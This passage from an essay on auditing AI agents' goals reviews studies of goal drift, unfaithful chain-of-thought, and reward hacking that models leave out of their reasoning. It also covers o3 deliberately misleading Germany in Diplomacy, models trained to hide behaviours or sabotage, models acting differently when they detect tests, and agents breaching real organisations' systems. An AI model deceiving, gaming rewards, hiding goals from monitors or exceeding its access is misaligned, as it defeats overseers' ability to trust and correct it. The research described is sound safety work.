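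A program can also enforce the plan by giving the network one step at a time. Oota and colleagues built four such programs for different types of plan. In the household tasks, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the plan only in its context to 92% with the best of these programs. That program runs several complete plans and keeps the best result, so it has more chances to succeed. A program that splits the task into subgoals reached 84%. The benefit was much smaller in software repair, where DeepSeek went from 36% to 44%. On Mind2Web, its best enforced plans did no better than no plan.

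Enforcement brings the agent closer to Cicero, where code connects the plan to the move. It guarantees the order of the steps but not that the agent finishes them. In the household tasks, the agents completed every step of their subgoal plans in 30% to 41% of cases before their budget ran out. The network still decides how to carry out each step, so enforcement would not remove a preference that affects those details.

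#### Plans that developers write

In many coding agents, the developer writes the plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. SWE-agent's standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and check the patch. The researchers removed, added or reordered steps, and compared the models GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

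They scored compliance as the geometric mean

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. If an agent finds the code, patches it and submits without writing any tests, it has carried out two of the four planned phases, so its PPC is 0.5. POC is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right order, and PPF falls when the agent adds phases that the plan doesn't mention. Labelling single actions was much easier than judging whole plans. Two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 320 actions.

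Without a plan in the prompt, the models followed their own workflows. Devstral-small went through most of the standard phases, while the DeepSeek models often just found the code and patched it. Some models tended to keep to their usual workflow even when a written plan differed from it. When the plan told the agent to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway, although less consistently than when they had no plan.

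This is direct evidence of a gap between the agent's stated plan and a tendency from training. The tendency here was harmless and often useful, since reproducing a bug is good practice. An auditor could expose less desirable tendencies in the same way, by removing or reversing an instruction and observing what the agent continues to do.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues suspect that error messages and file contents had been crowding out the original instruction. If so, a plan at the top of a long log may have much less influence on the later actions that an auditor wants to explain.

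### Plans that cannot work

An agent can follow its plan faithfully and still not do what the plan describes if the plan rests on a mistake. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) checked language models' plans against exact models of the task, which the language models never saw. One set of tasks involves placing hospital patients in suitable wards. Transfers and discharges leave beds dirty, so a plan that puts the next patient straight into one of these beds is invalid, even if it sounds sensible.

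In 1,800 trials on 50 tasks, the best combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when models had to write a complete plan before acting. When they acted step by step, the best result was 40%. The task did not force this drop, because the models could still have written a full plan first and then carried it out. Only 7% of their actions came after a fresh look at the current state.

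Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). In most of the others, they tried to carry out an impossible plan. A reader of such a plan would learn what the agent was trying to do but would wrongly predict the outcome. The failure resembles that of the rescue robot whose program is correct but whose beliefs are false.

Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, didn't help. Invalid actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. This is a reason for caution about any scheme in which one language model approves another's plans, though this critic looked for invalid actions, not dangerous ones, and had no more information than the agent. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each, all without extended reasoning, so its success rates are weak evidence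 about the strongest models of 2026.

Readers can't easily tell from a plan's text whether it will succeed either. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for the household tasks, and the grades barely correlated with success on individual tasks (at most 0.18). DeepSeek's highest-graded type of enforced plan succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 91% for its lowest-graded type.

### Whether an assigned goal lasts

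An agent should revise its plans as it learns more but keep its goal until someone changes it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agents received news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors that favoured the other goal, but none of these messages told them to change their goal.

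For each run, the researchers calculated φ, the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that suited its goal. They compared this with a run without pressure:

drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(under pressure)

with negative results counted as zero. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions, possibly because training had given them some preference for environmental goals. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift in every case. With such a prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language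 models process).

In another version, the agents first had to pursue one goal as a step towards the other. The longer this first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues link drift to pattern-matching, which became stronger as the context grew. A long record of earlier purchases can lead an agent to make more of them, as if it had been instructed to.

#### Newer models and inherited drift

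*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models barely drifted over 30 quarters of pressure against the profit goal. The prompt was even more explicit than in the earlier study, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted with it.

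The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had gradually abandoned its goal, then had it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although the original instruction was still in the prompt. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal consistently.

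Some agents stated the right goal but failed to carry it out. After the goal changed from low emissions to profit, several models invested all their new money in profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already owned. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. Part of it may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5 mini had a similar problem that went away when the prompt explicitly said that the budget included existing holdings. Either way, an overseer who read only the agent's stated goal would have missed the failure.

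The study also tested whether the written goal is settable. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the original instruction to ask for low emissions, without telling the agent about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. Cicero's planner uses a new value of λ the next time it runs, but in some language-model agents the history of earlier actions can outweigh a new goal.

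An agent's context may also contain more than one goal. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. An auditor would have to test how a particular model resolves such conflicts to know which text determines the agent's goal. Inherited drift followed a different pattern in a simulated emergency room, so the effects also depend on the setting.

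### Does written reasoning show what drove a decision?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. An overseer can use this text as evidence of how the model decided, but it may leave out something that affected the decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss early experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a suggestion in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the models could then argue for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried, because they thought agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and because GPT-4 didn't make these errors when they tried similar prompts.

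The drift experiments weaken the first reason. Emails from investors, search results and the record of an earlier agent's work can all bias an agent, and agents receive such material in normal use. As for the second reason, later tests found the same kind of omission in stronger models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Among cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25%, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

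The same team trained models in settings where they could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to exploit the flaw in almost every case, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed how the models were earning their reward.

A hint is an unfavourable test, however, because a model can use it without working anything out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that on harder tasks that need many steps, a model has to use the written text as working memory, so some of what drives its behaviour will probably appear there. They recommend that developers monitor this reasoning, but warn that the opportunity to do so is fragile. Training that rewards only results could make the text drift away from ordinary language, training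 on the text itself could teach models to write what looks acceptable, and new kinds of model might reason without text.

*Monitorability* is the extent to which an overseer can detect or predict behaviour of interest from an agent's written reasoning. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A chain of reasoning may misdescribe many small influences and still reveal a plan to cheat, which could be enough for a monitor that only has to catch cheating. But an auditor who wants to know the agent's complete objective needs more, because a lasting preference may affect many decisions without ever being so hard to act on that the agent has to write out steps.

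### Private notes in Diplomacy

When language models play Diplomacy, researchers can compare their private reasoning with their promises and moves. In 2025, Alex Duffy had several models play the full game against one another, each with a private diary. He reports in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* that before OpenAI's o3 turned on Germany, it wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and should prepare to exploit Germany's collapse.

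Cicero's intents contain only orders, so they couldn't have recorded an aim to mislead anyone, but o3 stated one explicitly in its note. The note is consistent with the messages and the attack, so a change of plan is an unlikely explanation. Like the messages Park and colleagues selected from Cicero's games, though, this is a striking example, and it doesn't show how often such deception occurs.

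Friendly diary entries are weaker evidence of intent. If the diary says France will support England, the message promises support, and France attacks, the model may have changed its plan after writing the entry. It may also have written a routine entry and chosen its orders on other grounds, since the program doesn't force the two to match. An auditor could find out by editing the diary and checking whether the orders change, the same test that applies to Cicero's intents.

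### Relying on written reasoning in 2026

Investigators already use agents' reasoning to explain serious incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in which it inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. This evidence was valuable because actions alone often fit several motives, as the same orders in Diplomacy can serve different objectives. But an inferred motive remains a hypothesis. If many agents run on the same neural network, agreement in their reasoning supports the hypothesis less than agreement among independent witnesses would, because the agents may all leave out the same influence.

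OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that monitorability has decreased. Lower monitorability makes a clean log less reassuring, because a monitor is less likely to notice any problem, but it doesn't mean that a model has hidden goals. If a newer model's reasoning contains fewer signs of misconduct than an older one's, the misconduct may have become rarer or only harder to detect. To estimate whether it has become rarer, overseers can give both models tasks in which independent evidence, such as a record of actions, shows whether misconduct occurred, and measure how much of it a monitor finds from the reasoning alone.

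## Looking for objectives inside end-to-end models

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drives its decisions, and a network that maps a game board directly to moves writes no reasoning. An overseer can still examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Researchers have found representations of goals and plans in activations and have changed behaviour by editing them. Others have trained language models to hide a behaviour and then tested whether auditors could discover it.

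### A goal location in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network from the same research on goal misgeneralisation as the CoinRun agent. The network has 3.5 million parameters and moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

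In about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner, three distances were enough to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to an agent that takes the best route. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different situations, and that cheese attracts it more when it looks close.

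To find where the network represents the cheese, they examined a layer about halfway through, which produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations, called channels. By looking at pictures of the channels, they found 11 whose activations were high wherever the cheese was. They then ran the network on one maze, but replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, but also something else that affects behaviour.

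Changing a single activation could also redirect the network. Mini and colleagues set one number in channel 55 to 5.5, at the point in the grid that corresponds to a chosen square, and the network often went to that area and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and calculated

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)^(1/n)

where π₁ to πₙ are the probabilities of the n moves along the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These numbers are less impressive than they look. With a probability of 0.695 per move, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a single other move is under 3%, although the network could stray and still arrive. Real cheese on the target square attracted the network more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network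 must track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues call these channels a goal representation, but the channels represent where the cheese is, not how strongly the network is drawn to it. The researchers also measured how the activations change when cheese is present. When they subtracted this difference, the network behaved in many mazes as if there were no cheese, but adding it didn't make the network seek the cheese more than before. Editing the channels is therefore closer to showing the network a false piece of cheese than to giving it a new goal, and an overseer who read them still wouldn't know when the network will head for the corner instead of the cheese.

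### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that plays Sokoban well has learned to plan, even though it has no built-in planner and no component for predicting the results of its moves.

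For every square, they asked which direction the agent will next step onto it from and which direction it will next push a box off it, if at all. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later in the game, so a network that represents them in advance has something like a plan.

The researchers looked for the answers with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that learn to read a concept from activations. Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers for each square. For every possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never), the probe learns 32 weights and calculates a score

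sₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers for the square and wₖ is the list of weights. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 more. A probe like this has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself, and similar probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse.

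The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. The routes developed over several rounds of computation, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes dropped a short, blocked route and built a longer one. Forcing the agent to wait five steps before its first move made the decoded plans more accurate.

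A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route:

g′ = g + w(never)

At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction leading into it until the agent or the box took that first step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

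| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | With random weights | Agent pushes the box along the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each percentage is based on 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The results with random weights also varied widely between sets of weights. Even so, the effect on the agent's own path is large in every layer.

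These plans are a lot like Cicero's intents. A person can read them, they drive the moves, and changing them changes the route. But they don't contain the objective. After a successful edit, the agent still put every box on a target, though less efficiently. The method also depended on a good guess about what a Sokoban plan would consist of, and such a guess is much harder to make for an agent that writes software or negotiates contracts.

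### Auditing games with language models

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue high reward by exploiting flaws in how rewards are assigned, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

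People can't replay the game once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human players with AI agents and reused the model from the first game. Their investigator agent found the root cause in 10–13% of attempts, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, and pooling findings from separate investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

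#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

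An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, from prompts that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
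| The model continues an answer that the helper has begun | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Edits to activations that should make the model more honest | 22.3% |

One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, a trace of its training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the tool for generating user messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

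Tools that read or edit activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty edits, for instance, often made a model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, one tool found activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

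Allowing ten guesses makes these success rates generous, and because every model had a hidden behaviour, the rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might do better with the same tools. Most of the planted behaviours are habits rather than objectives. Discovering that a model flatters its users is useful, but it doesn't reveal whether the flattery serves a purpose.

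### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to read activations without choosing the concepts in advance. Their *Jacobian lens* lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

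J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

h(ℓ) is the list of activations at that layer, and h(final) is the list at the last layer, from which the model computes its next word. The derivative measures how much each activation in h(final) changes when an activation in h(ℓ) changes slightly. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to any one text. Multiplying h(ℓ) by J(ℓ) and converting the result into word scores, as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words.

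In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activation with the rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such replacements brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

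The most interesting results for an auditor come from models that researchers trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared when a model seemed to detect that it was being tested. Removing these representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed, so good behaviour in a test may depend on the model detecting the test.

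A list containing "secretly" and "trick" is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify a victim or a purpose. The list is also easier to interpret if you already know what the researchers trained the model to do. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because the basic version covers only concepts that a single token can express.

The lens misses much of what a model does. The representations the lens reads account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the story took place. A constant preference could likewise affect every decision without the model being ready to put it into words.

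### Why finding a goal is weaker than reading one

The four questions give different answers for each of these methods.

| What the auditor finds | Legible? | Faithful? | Complete? | Settable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese location in the maze network | Yes, as a place on the map | Mostly | No, other parts also track the cheese | Partly |
| Plans in the Sokoban network | Yes, as arrows on the board | Yes, in the levels tested | No, they cover routes but not the objective | Yes, for routes |
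| Guesses from an auditing game | Yes, as sentences | Only if further tests confirm them | No | No, a guess gives no control |
| Words from the Jacobian lens | Yes, but without context | Partly, since exchanging them can change answers | No, most processing lies outside it | Partly |

No method does well on completeness, because a search through activations can't show what it has missed. If the Sokoban network also tended to keep boxes away from one wall for some other reason, probes for pushes and steps would show the effect on its routes but not the reason. With Cicero, a reader can see what the scoring rule leaves out, such as promises.

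Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model's representations in ways that people can interpret. A goal that develops gradually over a long training process could be more spread out. Natural goals may sometimes be easier to find, though, because nobody deliberately trains a model to hide them under questioning. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had trained three models to sabotage it but had not trained them to conceal this. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and accused neither of two harmless models.

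A clean audit result is stronger evidence when the audit usually finds hidden behaviours that exist. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. On the easiest models in *AuditBench*, the best tool found the behaviour 87% of the time, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. On the hardest models, the average success rate was 22%, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. In practice, the auditor doesn't know which rate applies.

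In 2026, several Claude models breached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. After examining the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also looked into the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in its incident, but could not identify a single cause. Anthropic had full access to the model and its training, which is more than any outside auditor is likely to get.

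### Using the same methods on modular agents

These methods examine what training has produced, which labelled goals and plans don't show. In Cicero, an auditor could apply them to the value network, as Bush and colleagues did to their own network. The auditor would record the value network's activations on many boards, train a probe for a concept such as whether Turkey is isolated, and add the probe's weights to the activations to see how the seven expected scores change. If Italy's expected score rose by more than Italy's results in similar games could justify, the auditor would have found a bias that would not appear in any log of intents.

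The modular design makes this search easier than in an end-to-end model, because the auditor knows what the value network is supposed to estimate. Meta could also train copies of the network with known biases and have auditors look for them. The share of biases they found would give some idea of how far to trust an audit that finds no bias in the real network.

The Jacobian lens might help audit Cicero's dialogue model. If the words for an attack were active while the model wrote a reassuring message to England, that would be evidence that the attack had influenced the message, even if the intent contained no sign of it. But the lens may show much less in Cicero's dialogue model, a small language model from 2022, than in the Claude models from 2025 and 2026 that Gurnee and colleagues studied. They found that larger Claude models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on instruction.

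### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes using powerful interpretability tools to set a model's goal directly, rather than to improve complicated alignment schemes. If a trained model contains a general-purpose search process, people would find where its goal is stored and replace it with the one they want. This method, known as "retargeting the search", would let people set an end-to-end model's objective after training, whereas Cicero's designers wrote its objective before training.

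The proposal assumes that the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it. Critics doubt this, because searching through many plans takes a lot of computation and training favours shortcuts. However many plans a model compared, most of the work would be in generating them, and the shortcuts for doing so may suit only the original goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines search with extensive specialised knowledge about which positions win. Changing its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible would be easy, but that knowledge would become useless. Cicero has the same problem, even though its goal is labelled, because a new scoring rule might not redirect it until Meta had retrained the value network.

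The experiments on trained networks support only half of Wentworth's assumption. The Sokoban network appears to search, and Bush and colleagues could redirect it. But its search extends routes backwards from the targets, which suggests that the goal is built into the way it plans rather than being a separate input. In the maze network, the position of the cheese is spread over at least 11 channels and some unidentified mechanisms, and attraction to the corner competes with attraction to the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed.

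People often change a language model's goal by writing a different prompt, but this works through the text, and in the investment experiments some models kept pursuing the old goal. If training has given a model a goal of its own, an overseer would need to find and replace that goal. No one has yet shown where such a goal is stored in a large language model, or that it is stored in one place.

Retargeting also needs better tools than monitoring does. An auditor who can detect only that "trick" is active while a model writes code can still send that code for review. But an overseer who finds and rewrites only part of a goal may leave the agent pursuing the new goal in some situations and the old one in others. After Mini and colleagues edited the maze network, for example, it sometimes still headed for the corner despite the false cheese.
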